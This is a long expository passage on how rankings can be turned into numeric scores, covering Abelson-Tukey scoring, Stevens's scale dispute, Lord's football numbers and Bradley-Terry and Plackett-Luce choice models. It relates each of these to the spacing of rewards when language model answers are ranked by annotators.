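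The signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to $r$, the correlation between the weights and the true averages. With $r^2=0.65$, the experimenter needs about 1.5 times as many observations as someone who knew the true spacing. Abelson and Tukey look for the weights that maximize the lowest $r^2$ over every spacing that fits the order.

With four items, there are infinitely many spacings to guard against, but only three matter. These are the step patterns, in which all the distance falls in one gap:

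- The best item stands above three equal ones.
- The top two are equal and stand above the bottom two, which are also equal.
- Three equal items stand above the worst.

Any other spacing is a sum of these steps, each multiplied by the size of its gap. For instance, the utilities 3, 2.9, 2.8 and 0 combine 0.1 of the top step, 0.1 of the middle step and 2.8 of the bottom step. For increasing scores, the correlation with such a sum is at least as high as the lowest correlation with any single step. This is because the scores' inner product with the sum equals the sum of their inner products with the multiplied steps, while the length of a sum of vectors is at most the sum of their lengths.

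Abelson and Tukey prove that the best solution is unique. Reversing the order of the items leaves the problem unchanged, so the solution must be symmetric and have the form $a, b, -b, -a$. Its squared correlation with the top step, and with the bottom step, is

$$\frac{a^2}{\tfrac34\cdot 2(a^2+b^2)},$$

and with the middle step it is

$$\frac{(a+b)^2}{2(a^2+b^2)}.$$

When $b<a$, increasing $b$ relative to $a$ lowers the first expression and raises the second, so the smaller of the two is greatest when they are equal. This happens when $a+b=a/\sqrt{3/4}$. Setting $a=\sqrt{3/4}\approx0.87$ gives $b=1-a\approx0.13$. All three squared correlations are then $1/(2a^2+2b^2)=0.65$.

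| Scores | $r^2$ if only the top gap is real | $r^2$ if only the middle gap is real | $r^2$ if only the bottom gap is real | Guaranteed $r^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abelson and Tukey | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Normal | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Equal steps | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Exponential | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

The Abelson-Tukey scores put 42% of the range in each of the end gaps and only 15% in the middle one. This protection lowers $r^2$ only to 0.97 if the true utilities are evenly spaced. Exponential scores do best if the top answer is much better than the rest, but they do much worse than the other scores if the bottom answer is much worse than the rest.

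For four items the advantage over equal steps is small. It grows with longer lists. The same balancing for $n$ items gives position $k$ the score

$$c_k=\sqrt{(k-1)\Big(1-\frac{k-1}{n}\Big)}-\sqrt{k\Big(1-\frac{k}{n}\Big)}.$$

For nine items, the longest list that InstructGPT's annotators ranked, the guarantee is 0.49, compared with 0.36 for normal scores and 0.30 for equal steps. Abelson and Tukey also give a recipe for calculating scores by hand, which they call "linear-2-4". It starts from equal steps centred on zero, quadruples the two end scores and doubles the scores next to them. Four items get 6, 1, −1 and −6, with a guarantee only slightly below the maximum. For lists of up to 50 items, the recipe keeps more than 90% of the best possible guarantee.

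They recommend these scores for careful work when only the order is known, and say that other scores may be preferable if there is more information about the spacing. In the painkiller example, anyone who knows that D gives a dangerous dose has a reason to widen the bottom gap.

The sociologist Sanford Labovitz thought that the choice of numbers hardly mattered. *The Assignment of Numbers to Rank Order Categories* (Labovitz, 1970) compared increasing scoring systems, 18 of them generated at random by a computer. Labovitz treated each in turn as the "true" system, found that the rest correlated with it almost perfectly, and concluded that researchers could treat ordinal variables as if they had equal intervals. His article was part of a dispute that the psychologist S. S. Stevens began in 1946 with his classification of scales. Labovitz's result concerns typical spacings, whereas Abelson and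 Tukey's guarantee concerns the worst one. Random increasing numbers seldom put nearly all the distance in one gap, but the utilities of real answers can easily do so. The painkiller utilities with one good answer (3, 0.2, 0.1, 0) and with one bad answer (3, 2.9, 2.8, 0) have a correlation of only 0.42.

A high correlation within each list doesn't make scores comparable between lists. Abelson-Tukey scores, like the others in the table, put the best and worst answers the same distance apart on every prompt. Whitfill and Slocum's theorem shows that this kind of rescaling is unsafe.

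### Later criticism of normalised ranks

Researchers still replace measurements with normal scores, often because the data are skewed and the statistical methods they use assume normality. The transform discards the real gaps between measurements, but those gaps were available, so researchers can check what the substitution does.

Solomon and Sawilowsky tested the four approximations on educational and psychological scores. They drew samples of 5 to 1,000 scores from eight real distributions, 10,000 times each, and converted the scores to a scale meant to have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. All four formulas produced the correct mean. The standard deviation was off by an average of 1.1 for rankits, the most accurate method, and 1.6 for van der Waerden's. Errors were larger in small samples and skewed distributions. Van der Waerden's formula was off by 4.1 in small samples from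 a distribution in which at least half of the people had scored zero.

Some of this error would remain even with exact normal scores, because expected values vary less than the draws they summarise. The squares of the four exact scores average 0.57, while a standard normal distribution has a variance of 1. The assumed normal shape is also rare, which is a more basic problem. Solomon and Sawilowsky cite a 1989 survey by Theodore Micceri, who examined 440 large sets of test and questionnaire scores. Only 19 were even approximately normal, and none passed a formal test of normality. These scores are not utilities, but the finding makes it hard to treat the normal curve as a safe default for human judgments.

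Geneticists apply the same transform to traits such as body weight, but they have argued over its use. In *Normalizing a large number of quantitative traits using empirical normal quantile transformation*, Peng, Yu and colleagues (2007) defend it for studies with too many traits to examine one by one. They concede that it may lose information, but in their simulations it controlled false positives and retained good power to detect real effects.

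Normal scores become a problem when a conclusion depends on the gaps between values. Pain, Dudbridge and Ronald (2018), in *Are your covariates under control?*, examined the common practice of removing the influence of a variable such as age and then normalising what remains. The second step can bring the influence back. Suppose three younger people have remainders of −3, 1 and 2, and three older people have −2, −1 and 3. Both groups average zero, so no difference by age is left. Replacing the six numbers with normal scores gives the younger group an average of −0.14 and the older group 0.14.

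Studies of how genes and environments interact are even more vulnerable to distortion from rank normalisation, because an interaction is a difference between two gaps. Simulations in *Quantification of the overall contribution of gene-environment interaction for obesity-related traits* showed that normalising ranks can change a true interaction arbitrarily when the data are skewed. *Mining for gene-environment and gene-gene interactions* reports that earlier searches for genetic variants that affect a trait's variability, a possible sign of interactions, had found too many false positives after the same transform.

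Replacing averages with scores based on their ranks can make an interaction disappear. Suppose a variant raises the average weight of active people from 70 to 71 kg and that of inactive people from 75 to 81 kg, so its effect is six times as large in inactive people. Ranking the four averages and replacing them with normal scores makes the effect 0.73 in both groups.

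## 1946 to 1993: the dispute over what ranks permit

In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales into four types and said which statistics suit each one. He proposed this rule to stop researchers from drawing conclusions that depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers. Several textbooks adopted the rule, and many statisticians attacked it.

Stevens was answering a British committee that had spent most of the 1930s debating whether anyone can measure a sensation. Its 19 members argued over the sone scale of loudness, which Stevens had helped to develop, and never agreed. Stevens thought they disagreed about what "measurement" meant. He defined it broadly, as assigning numerals to objects or events according to rules. The useful question was then how far someone could change the numerals without making the scale invalid.

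| Scale | Example | Changes that leave the scale intact | A statistic it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Numbers on football shirts | Any swap that keeps different labels different | Most common value |
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals | Any monotone transformation | Median |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | Any affine transformation | Mean |
| Ratio | Length | Multiplying by a positive constant | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |

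Each scale in the table allows fewer changes to the scores than the one above it and supports more statistics. A statistic suits a scale if it identifies the same case after every allowed change. For example, squaring a set of positive scores leaves the same person at the median, but the person who was at the mean may no longer be at the mean.

A ranking is an ordinal scale in these terms. Average reward requires something close to an interval scale, because Whitfill and Slocum's theorem allows only affine changes and a separate constant for each prompt.

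Stevens did not apply the rule strictly. He conceded that most of the scales psychologists used were ordinal and that averaging scores on them often gave fruitful results, but he warned that such averages are in error to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal.

### Two averages that change places

The Mohs scale ranks ten minerals by which can scratch which. Revelle (2025), in *An introduction to Psychometric Theory*, compares these ranks with hardness measured by an instrument. Two pairs of minerals show the problem with averaging ranks.

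| Pair | Mohs ranks | Average rank | Measured hardness | Average hardness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talc and corundum | 1 and 9 | 5 | 0.59 and 949 | 475 |
| Apatite and orthoclase | 5 and 6 | 5.5 | 5.2 and 37.2 | 21 |

Both scales put the four minerals in the same order. Apatite and orthoclase have a higher average rank than talc and corundum, but less than a twentieth of their average hardness.

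A developer could obey Stevens's rule by judging each policy on its median answer. In the earlier painkiller example, the answers are ranked A, B, C, D, and D gives a dangerous dose. If a policy gives A 51% of the time and D 49% of the time, its median answer is A. By this criterion it beats a policy that always gives B, whatever the utilities are. The comparison uses no arbitrary numbers, but it also ignores the harm done by D.

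### Lord's football numbers

Frederic Lord worked at the Educational Testing Service, an American test developer. In *On the Statistical Treatment of Test Scores*, Lord (1952) set out to dispel what he called a "libel" on test scores and most of the statistical work done with them, and a year later he made his case with a story.

In Lord's *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (1953), a retired professor sells shirt numbers from a vending machine. He used to teach his students not to add test scores, and shirt numbers are even less suited to arithmetic because they only identify players. The freshman team complains that its 1,600 numbers are too low. A statistician calculates that the machine's numbers have a mean of 54.3 and a standard deviation of 16.0, while the freshmen's have a mean of 50.3.

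If the machine is fair, the mean of 1,600 draws has a standard deviation of $16/\sqrt{1600}=0.4$, so the freshmen's mean is 10 standard deviations too low. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, puts the chance of a deviation that large below 1 in 100, so someone has probably tampered with the machine. The professor protests that these are not even ordinal numbers. "The numbers don't know that," the statistician replies. The professor then draws more than a billion samples of 1,600, and only two have means as far from 54.3 as the freshmen's.

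Bennett (1954), in *On the Statistical Mistreatment of Index Numbers*, answered that such arithmetic gives "precisely meaningless" information about the players. For example, if Bob Smyth wears number 2 and Joe Faguda wears number 6, the arithmetic implies that three Smyths equal one Faguda. If the team had worn arbitrary symbols instead, nobody would have tried to average them.

Thirty years later the psychologists James Townsend and F. Gregory Ashby defended Stevens again. They held that a statement is either meaningful or not. They also wrote that the relevance of Lord's remark to measurement "eludes us". Gaito (1986) quotes this line with some irritation in *Some Issues in the Measurement-Statistics Controversy*.

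Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009) give a better reply to Lord in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*. They point out that the statistician's conclusion is about the machine, not the players. His test on the mean detects only a bias towards low or high numbers, so it would probably have missed the removal of all the numbers from 1 to 30 and from 70 to 99. They argue that this bias is measured on an interval scale, in which case Lord's story obeys Stevens's rule.

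Lord was right about the arithmetic, since Chebyshev's inequality applies to any list of numbers. But his statistician only had to find out whether a sample was random. A developer who averages rewards wants to know which policy gives people better answers, so the rewards must correspond to how good the answers are. Gaito sided with Lord and wanted to keep measurement out of the statistical analysis, but he accepted that it matters when a researcher plans a study and interprets the results.

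Mayo-Wilson's *Measured Inference* builds a middle position on a similar distinction and illustrates it with a 1978 argument by the psychologist Geoffrey Loftus. Suppose that between two tests, recall falls by about 25 percentage points in one group and by 8 in another. The first group seems to have forgotten more. Mayo-Wilson draws a curve on which recall always improves as memory strength increases. On this curve, memory strength falls by 0.2 in the first group and by 0.3 in the second. The statistics correctly describe the recall rates, but a conclusion about memory needs a further assumption about the curve.

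### A raffle ticket numbered 126

Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, argue that the rule wrongly treats scale type as a fixed property of the data, when it depends on how the data are used. In their main example, guests at a reception received raffle tickets numbered from 1 in order of arrival, and the winning number was 126. One guest checked whether her ticket matched, which treats the number as nominal. She then looked round and remarked that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room, which treats it as a count on a ratio scale.

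In Velleman and Wilkinson's example, a guest with ticket 56 realised that he had arrived too early to win, which is an ordinal reading. Had he known how regularly guests arrived, he could have used the difference of 70 tickets between his and the winning one to estimate how much longer he should have waited, which is an interval reading. Velleman and Wilkinson conclude that scale type depends on the question and on whatever else the analyst knows, and is not a fixed property of the data.

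They also object that the rule wastes information. A slightly miscalibrated postal balance does not give exact intervals, but treating its readings only as ranks would discard most of their information about weight. Some statistics also do not fit the scale types. Dropping the highest and lowest few values before averaging gives a trimmed mean, and dropping more values gradually turns the mean into the median. There is no obvious point at which the statistic stops requiring an interval scale.

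Even an interval scale may not determine which average to use. Velleman and Wilkinson cite the psychologist Norman Anderson, who noted that researchers can record the same process as a duration or a speed. Suppose one runner covers a kilometre in 3 minutes and another kilometre in 9, while a second runner takes 5 minutes each time. The first runner has the longer average time, 6 minutes against 5, but also the higher average speed, 13.3 km/h against 12.

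The raffle argument is persuasive, but it gives little help to someone who has only a ranking. The ticket numbers could answer questions about attendance because the guests knew that the staff had handed out tickets one by one, starting at 1. The positions of four ranked answers come with no such information. The developer's question is also fixed in advance, since reinforcement learning maximises average reward. Velleman and Wilkinson themselves advise analysts to check afterwards whether the data can reasonably be expected to have the scale that a conclusion requires. Scores of 3, 2, 1, 0 for a ranking would pass that check only if there were some reason to think the answers were evenly spaced.

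### Labovitz's twenty scorings

Labovitz used 36 occupations, with prestige ratings from a 1947 survey, to support his claim that the choice of scores hardly matters. He scored them with 18 sets of random numbers between 1 and 10,000, with the prestige ratings themselves, and with equally spaced numbers.

All 190 correlations between the 20 scorings were above 0.90, and 157 were at least 0.97. Equal steps did especially well, correlating at 0.97 or higher with every other scoring. The choice of scoring also made little difference when testing a practical question, whether men in prestigious occupations had higher suicide rates. The correlation between prestige and suicide was weak under all 20 scorings, between 0.09 and 0.15.

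The random scorings varied less than "random" suggests. In the five that Labovitz prints, no gap between neighbouring scores is more than a fifth of the total range, whereas in the painkiller example with one bad answer, the gap between C and D is 93% of the range. Labovitz acknowledged that choosing the numbers systematically might give less consistent results.

The length of the list also matters. When Labovitz used only 10 occupations, the correlation with suicide ranged from 0.15 to 0.41. Annotators for a reward model usually rank fewer than ten responses at a time.

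Equal-step scores can also correlate highly with the true utilities and still lead to a large error in a decision. Suppose the best 35 of 36 answers have utilities from 36 down to 2 in steps of 1, and the worst answer is dangerous and has a utility of −34. The gap above the worst answer is larger than the range of the other 35. Scores in equal steps from 36 down to 1 still have a correlation of 0.91 with these utilities, within the range that Labovitz found. Under those scores, a coin toss between the best and worst answers is worth 18.5, which is higher than the scores of half the answers. Its true expected utility is 1, which is worse than always giving the second-worst answer.

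The minerals' Mohs ranks have a correlation of 0.94 with the logarithm of their measured hardness. Yet talc and corundum have a higher average log hardness than apatite and orthoclase (1.37 against 1.14) but a lower average rank.

Labovitz thought Abelson and Tukey's worst cases were highly unlikely. That view is reasonable for occupational prestige but much less so for answers to medical questions.

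### Ranking the gaps

The psychologist Joel Michell criticised Stevens for being too permissive. Michell (2008) explains in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science* that anyone who accepts Stevens's definition will call a procedure measurement if it assigns numbers by a rule, whether or not the thing in question comes in quantities. In a 1990 book that *Scientific Measurement* summarises, he had also complained that Stevens's influence had drawn attention away from the scaling methods of Thurstone and Clyde Coombs.

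As Revelle explains, the psychologist Coombs distinguished between comparing two items and comparing the gap within one pair of items to the gap within another. For example, someone might say that the step from C down to D is larger than the step from A down to B, without putting a number on either. An ordered metric scale ranks both the items and the gaps between them. It carries more information than an ordinal scale but less than an interval scale. *ResponseRank* later applied a related idea to reward models.

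In 1956 the psychologist Sidney Siegel published a way to obtain such a scale from choices between gambles. Suppose someone prefers a coin toss between A and D to a coin toss between B and C. If $u$ is the person's utility, then

$$\tfrac12u(A)+\tfrac12u(D)>\tfrac12u(B)+\tfrac12u(C),$$

and rearranging gives

$$u(A)-u(B)>u(C)-u(D).$$

The choice shows that, in the gambling sense of utility, the gap between A and B is larger than the gap between C and D.

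Four items ranked A to D have six gaps between them, which makes 15 pairs of gaps to compare. The ranking already settles nine of these comparisons. For example, the gap from A to D must be larger than the gap from A to B. Two of the remaining six comparisons must have the same answer. If the gap from A to C is larger than the gap from B to D, then the gap from A to B must be larger than the gap from C to D, because both of the longer gaps include the gap from B to C. This gives a small test of Michell's concern. If someone answers these two comparisons differently, no set of utilities fits their answers.

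Rescaling the painkiller utilities with one bad answer so that A is 1 and D is 0 puts B at 0.97 and C at 0.93. The ranking alone allows C to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the annotator also says that the gap between C and D is larger than the gap between A and C, then C must be above 0.5. In Siegel's terms, the annotator would take C for certain over a coin toss between A and D.

More items narrow the range further. Let E be a vague answer with a utility of 0.60 and F a somewhat better one with a utility of 0.85. The annotator still reports only which gaps are larger.

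| Answers ranked | Judgments about gaps | What they imply for C |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | C to D is larger than A to C | Above 0.5 |
| A, B, C, E, D | E to D is larger than A to E, and C to E is larger than A to C | Above 0.75 |
| A, B, C, F, E, D | As in the row above, and F to E is larger than A to F, and C to F is larger than A to C | Above 0.875 |

In the second row, the first judgment puts E above 0.5. The second puts C more than halfway from E to A, so C is above 0.75. The same step can be repeated with F. Each new answer halves the range in which C can lie, although the annotator never gives a number.

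Roger Shepard, a psychologist who developed methods for recovering distances from ordinal data, showed in 1966 that, in general, the order of the gaps between items comes close to fixing an interval scale as the number of items grows. The number of gaps grows much faster than the number of items, from six with four items to 190 with 20, so the comparisons constrain each item's position more tightly. Velleman and Wilkinson mention Shepard's earlier work as a case where analysts get useful numerical scales from ranks, contrary to Stevens's rule. However, those scales come from ranked gaps, which contain information that a ranking of the items lacks.

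With only a few items, the order of the gaps between them leaves much undetermined. For A, B, C and D, it shows whether always giving B is better than giving A half the time and D half the time, but not whether it is better than giving A 90% of the time and D 10%. That depends on whether B is above 0.9 on a scale where D is 0 and A is 1.

Adding items helps only if some of them fall inside the large gap. If the developer adds ten more correct answers close to A, B and C, the annotator can report that D is further below the group than the group is wide, but that distance could be twice the group's width or a thousand times it. As with Thurstone's method, the remedy is to include answers of intermediate quality.

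## 1952 to 2021: choice models that read strength from inconsistency

Asking annotators which of two gaps is larger gives them extra work. Choice models are meant to get the same information from ordinary comparisons, by counting how often people contradict themselves or each other. Thurstone proposed this in 1927. *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets* (Ryan, 2015) describes an experiment in which 24 people faced the same 28 choices between lotteries on three consecutive days. They often changed their answers, even though they could say that they were indifferent.

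### From pairs to full rankings

In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry gave each item a positive number $v$ and set the chance that item $i$ beats item $j$ at $v_i/(v_i+v_j)$. An item with $v=6$ beats an item with $v=3$ two times out of three. Substituting $v_i=e^{r_i}$, where $r_i$ is the item's score, gives the logistic formula that reward models use.

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the same formula in 1959 from an axiom about larger sets. In Marden's soft drink example, the axiom requires that the chance of picking Coke from Coke, Pepsi, 7-Up and Sprite equal the chance of picking either cola from those four, times the chance of picking Coke when only the two colas are on offer. It follows that the odds of Coke against Pepsi do not depend on the other drinks, and that the chance of choosing an item from any set is its $v$ divided by the sum of the $v$s in the set.

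The statistician Robin Plackett applied this to complete orders in 1975, with a horse race as the example. Luce's rule gives each horse's chance of winning. The same rule, applied to the horses that remain, gives the chances for second place, and so on down the field. The probability of the order $1, 2, \dots, n$ is therefore

$$P(1\succ 2\succ\dots\succ n)=\prod_{k=1}^{n-1}\frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{n}e^{r_j}}.$$

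This is the Plackett-Luce model. If A, B and C have $v$s of 6, 3 and 1, their scores are 1.79, 1.10 and 0, and the six possible orders have these probabilities:

| Order | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6/10 × 3/4 | 45.0% |
| A, C, B | 6/10 × 1/4 | 15.0% |
| B, A, C | 3/10 × 6/7 | 25.7% |
| B, C, A | 3/10 × 1/7 | 4.3% |
| C, A, B | 1/10 × 6/9 | 6.7% |
| C, B, A | 1/10 × 3/9 | 3.3% |

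A finishes above B in three of these orders, whose probabilities add up to 66.7%. That equals the Bradley-Terry probability for A and B alone, so the model is consistent across pairs and longer rankings. According to *Logit Models for Sets of Ranked Items*, economists and marketing researchers developed the model independently. Economists called it the rank-ordered logit, and marketing researchers called it the exploded logit because it breaks one ranking into a series of choices.

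### One ranking fits any spacing

The model is usually fitted by maximum likelihood, which finds the scores that make the observed rankings most probable. If the only data are one annotator's ranking of A, B, C, no such scores exist, because the ranking's probability keeps rising towards 100% as the gaps between scores grow. The probability is 49% with gaps of 1 between neighbours, 76% with gaps of 2, 98.7% with gaps of 5 and 99.99% with gaps of 10.

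The ranking does not determine the ratio of the gaps either. It has a probability of 99.3% with a top gap of 5 and a bottom gap of 50, and the same probability with a top gap of 50 and a bottom gap of 5. Doubling the gaps raises this probability in both cases.

Thurstone's method has the same problem with unanimous votes, and here too disagreement determines only the gaps between items whose order is disputed. If three annotators rank the items A, B, C and a fourth ranks them B, A, C, the estimated gap between A and B is $\ln 3\approx1.10$, but C's estimated score still falls without limit because every annotator ranks it last.

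### What repeated choices identify

With enough repeated choices, the spacing can be recovered without assuming a particular curve. The economist Gerard Debreu gave conditions for this in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958). Let $P(a,b)$ be the share of occasions on which someone chooses $a$ over $b$. Debreu's theorem, as Ryan states it, says when there is a utility function $u$ such that

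$$P(a,b)\ge P(c,d)\quad\text{if and only if}\quad u(a)-u(b)\ge u(c)-u(d).$$

The shares order the utility gaps, which is what an ordered metric scale requires. Two conditions are enough for the shares to do this. The quadruple condition is that $P(a,b)\ge P(a',b')$ exactly when $P(a,a')\ge P(b,b')$. The solvability condition is that if $a$ beats $b$ at least 80% of the time and beats $c$ at most 80% of the time, there is some option that $a$ beats exactly 80% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage.

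Solvability makes it possible to build a scale of evenly spaced options. If A beats B 75% of the time, we can find a C that B beats 75% of the time, and then a D that C beats 75% of the time. Equal shares mean equal gaps, so the four options are evenly spaced, whatever curve relates shares to gaps. This method needs a rich supply of options. Lotteries provide one because their probabilities can vary continuously, but a handful of sampled responses does not.

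The quadruple condition can fail even when choices look orderly. In an example from Ryan, the higher-utility option is chosen more often as the utility gap grows, but never more than 75% of the time. Take three options with utilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.25. The first beats the second 55% of the time, but each beats the third 75% of the time, so the shares do not show that the first is further above the third than the second is. Real choice shares have a similar ceiling at 100%, and Debreu's method cannot compare gaps large enough to reach it.

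### Noise distributions

A researcher with few options has to assume a curve instead. In Thurstone's framework, this means assuming a distribution for the noise that momentarily raises or lowers each item's score. Holman and Marley showed that Luce's model follows if this distribution is the double exponential, for which the probability that the noise is below $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-x})$. In *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, Yellott (1977) later asked whether any other distribution leads to the same model.

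When people choose only between pairs, the double exponential is one of several noise distributions that produce the Bradley-Terry formula. The formula requires only that the difference between two items' noises follow a logistic distribution. Once people also choose from sets of three, the double exponential is the only one that produces Luce's model, provided that the noises are independent and have the same distribution for every item. Yellott had also conjectured that choices from three items are always enough to distinguish different noise distributions. He later found a counterexample, but it doesn't affect the result about Luce's model.

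Yellott also gave a reason someone might want this distribution. If a person chooses one drink from a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then chooses again from ten identical servings of each, the chance of choosing coffee should presumably stay the same. With double exponential noise it does, because the highest of ten draws has the same distribution as a single draw, shifted up by a constant that is the same for every drink. With normal noise, the highest of ten draws also varies less than a single draw, so the most popular drink would be chosen more often.

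### How the link function changes the spacing

Luce noticed in 1959 that the logistic and normal curves predict almost the same choices between pairs. They agree less well about the distance between the two options. The table shows the distance each curve assigns to a given choice share, as a multiple of the distance it assigns to a 75% share. The first curve comes from uniform noise, which is bounded, and the last from Cauchy noise, in which very large errors are fairly common.

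| Share preferring the better item | Uniform noise | Normal | Logistic | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| 75% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 99% | 2.9 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 31.8 |
| 99.9% | 3.3 | 4.6 | 6.3 | 318 |

Suppose that 75% of annotators prefer painkiller answer A to B, and 99% prefer B to the dangerous answer D. If the normal curve is right, a policy that mixes A and D must give A more than 78% of the time to beat a policy that always gives B. The threshold is 81% with the logistic curve and 97% with the Cauchy curve, so the same votes can justify quite different attitudes to risk.

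More comparisons can help show which curve fits, but many may be needed. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each with 75% of the votes. The logistic curve predicts that A will beat C with 90.0% of the votes, and the normal curve predicts 91.1%. Even if the first two shares were known exactly, separating these predictions by two standard errors would take nearly 3,000 comparisons of A and C. Cauchy noise predicts 85%, so it is much easier to rule out.

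Whitfill and Slocum argue that the logistic curve does not fit language model data. They asked annotators how much they would pay to get the better of two responses, and the distribution of amounts was more peaked than a logistic distribution, with thinner tails. This is weak evidence against the logistic curve because the amounts come from thousands of different pairs, and the Bradley-Terry model restricts only the noise in judgments of the same pair.

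### Noise in the lower ranks

The Plackett-Luce model assumes that people choose equally reliably at every place in the ranking. A simple test is to fit the model to people's first choices, then add their second choices, then their third. If the model is right, the estimates become more precise but do not systematically change.

In practice, the estimates often do change as lower ranks are added. Yan and Yoo (2014), in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*, trace this finding to a 1982 paper by Chapman and Staelin. Hausman and Ruud, in *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data* (1987), observed that the estimates often shrink steadily with each added rank. The model measures scores in units of noise, so shrinking estimates suggest that the noise grows further down the list. The common explanation is that ranking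 many items is tiring and people know best what they like most. Ben-Akiva and colleagues suggested in 1992 that people may build a ranking as a sequence of separate choices and can change how they decide from one rank to the next.

Extra noise of this kind would distort the spacing. If the noise is twice as large in the lower places, a gap that would have produced a 90% share produces only 75%. A model that assumes constant noise then estimates the gap at half its true size, so it understates the differences between poor answers.

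Yan and Yoo show that the same pattern can arise when people are equally reliable at every rank. They take three items spaced 1.11 apart and calculate what the logit models would estimate from unlimited data if the noise were uniform or normal, with the same variance as the double exponential noise the models assume.

| True noise | Data used | Estimated gap, first to second | Estimated gap, second to third |
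|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | First choices only | 0.94 | 1.27 |
| Uniform | Full rankings | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Normal | First choices only | 1.02 | 1.30 |
| Normal | Full rankings | 1.02 | 0.95 |

Adding the lower ranks shrinks the total distance by 17% with uniform noise and 15% with normal noise. It also changes which gap looks larger, although the true gaps are equal. Shrinking estimates therefore don't prove that people ranked carelessly. Yan and Yoo do not deny that people rank inconsistently, but they want estimation methods that can separate inconsistency from a wrong noise distribution. Either one can distort the estimated gaps.

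### Visible differences and important ones

A choice share measures how easily people see a difference, not how much it matters, and a better curve would not fix this. Whitfill and Slocum give an example with two pairs of responses. In the first, the responses are identical except for an obvious spelling error. In the second, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone will choose the better response in both pairs. If both shares are 99%, the Bradley-Terry model gives both pairs the same gap of 4.6.

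*Choice-based cardinal utility* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2016) recounts a related difficulty that the statistician Leonard Savage raised in a letter to Luce. A boy wavers between a pony and an ordinary bicycle, slightly favouring the pony, and between the pony and a better bicycle, slightly favouring the bicycle. But he takes the better bicycle over the ordinary one without hesitation. If he chooses his slight favourite 52% of the time in each of the first two choices, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that he will choose the better bicycle over the ordinary one only 54% of the time.

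A curve that rises very steeply just above 52% could fit those three shares, but no curve can fit a slightly changed example. If the boy is also offered a second pony, identical to the first but with a nicer saddle, he will almost always take it over the first pony, yet he will still waver between it and the ordinary bicycle. The second pony's utility is further above the bicycle's than above the first pony's, so if shares depended only on utility gaps, he would almost always choose it over the bicycle too. The response without the spelling error is like the second pony. It nearly always beats the misspelt version, but it may do hardly any better than that version against a quite different response.

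These choices violate strong transitivity, which requires that if $a$ usually beats $b$ and $b$ usually beats $c$, then $a$ beats $c$ at least as often as $a$ beats $b$ and at least as often as $b$ beats $c$. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) reports that violations occur in a robust class of cases, and notes that the models of Debreu and Luce do not account for how easy two options are to tell apart. In the paper's own model, how often one option beats another depends on the utility gap divided by a distance between the options. Two near-identical responses are a small distance apart, so even a tiny utility gap can produce a lopsided vote. The votes alone therefore cannot be used to determine how much of the lopsidedness comes from utility.

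Baccelli and Mongin also object on principle. The axioms behind these models concern how often people choose things, not how much more they prefer one thing to another, so calling the resulting gaps strength of preference needs a separate justification. Baccelli and Mongin are more sympathetic to a 1955 proposal by the philosopher Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet. For example, someone who has a toaster and a waxer can choose between trading the toaster for a waffle iron and trading the waxer for a blender. This choice directly compares the two gaps in preference, and it doesn't rely on the person making mistakes.

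### When a majority prefers the worse option

Choice shares do not even show which option has the higher utility without an assumption about noise. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) makes this point about models that add random noise to utility. Suppose option $x$ is better than $y$ by 1 on 80% of occasions and worse by 10 on the other 20%. Someone who always picks the better option at that moment chooses $x$ 80% of the time, but $y$ is better by 1.2 on average. The same arithmetic applies to a group in which 80% of people prefer $x$ by 1 and 20% prefer $y$ by 10.

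Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that if the noise in the utility difference is symmetric around zero, the option chosen more than half the time has the higher utility. If the noise also has the same distribution for every pair, choice shares reveal the order of options that nobody has compared directly. For example, if $z$ beats $x$ less often than it beats $y$, then $x$ is better than $y$. Nobody can check these assumptions from choice data alone, because utility is unobserved. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues solve this by using response times, which later researchers have also applied to reward models.

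Assumptions about noise can affect scientific conclusions. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite a study of choices between lotteries by Buschena and Zilberman. Under the assumption of constant noise, the choices seemed to contradict expected utility theory. When the noise could vary between choices, rival theories no longer fitted the same data better than expected utility theory did.

### Evidence that the assumption often works

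These models are supported by good evidence that people choose more consistently when the difference between the options is larger. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call this perhaps one of the most robust facts in psychology for judgments with a correct answer, such as which of two lights is brighter. It also holds for some matters of taste. In a 1937 study of favourite colours, people's choices were more consistent when their separate ratings of the colours were further apart. In 1951 Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee estimated people's utilities from bets they accepted about half the time. On the other bets, people chose the better option more often when the estimated gap in utility was larger.

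These results support a rising curve, but not the same curve for every kind of difference. The assumption of a single curve is most plausible when the pairs are about equally hard to compare, which may be roughly true of several full-length answers that one model gives to the same prompt. It is least plausible when some pairs differ by one obvious detail and others differ in many ways at once. The curve's exact shape matters little for contested pairs, since the uniform, normal and logistic columns of the table nearly agree up to a share of 90%.

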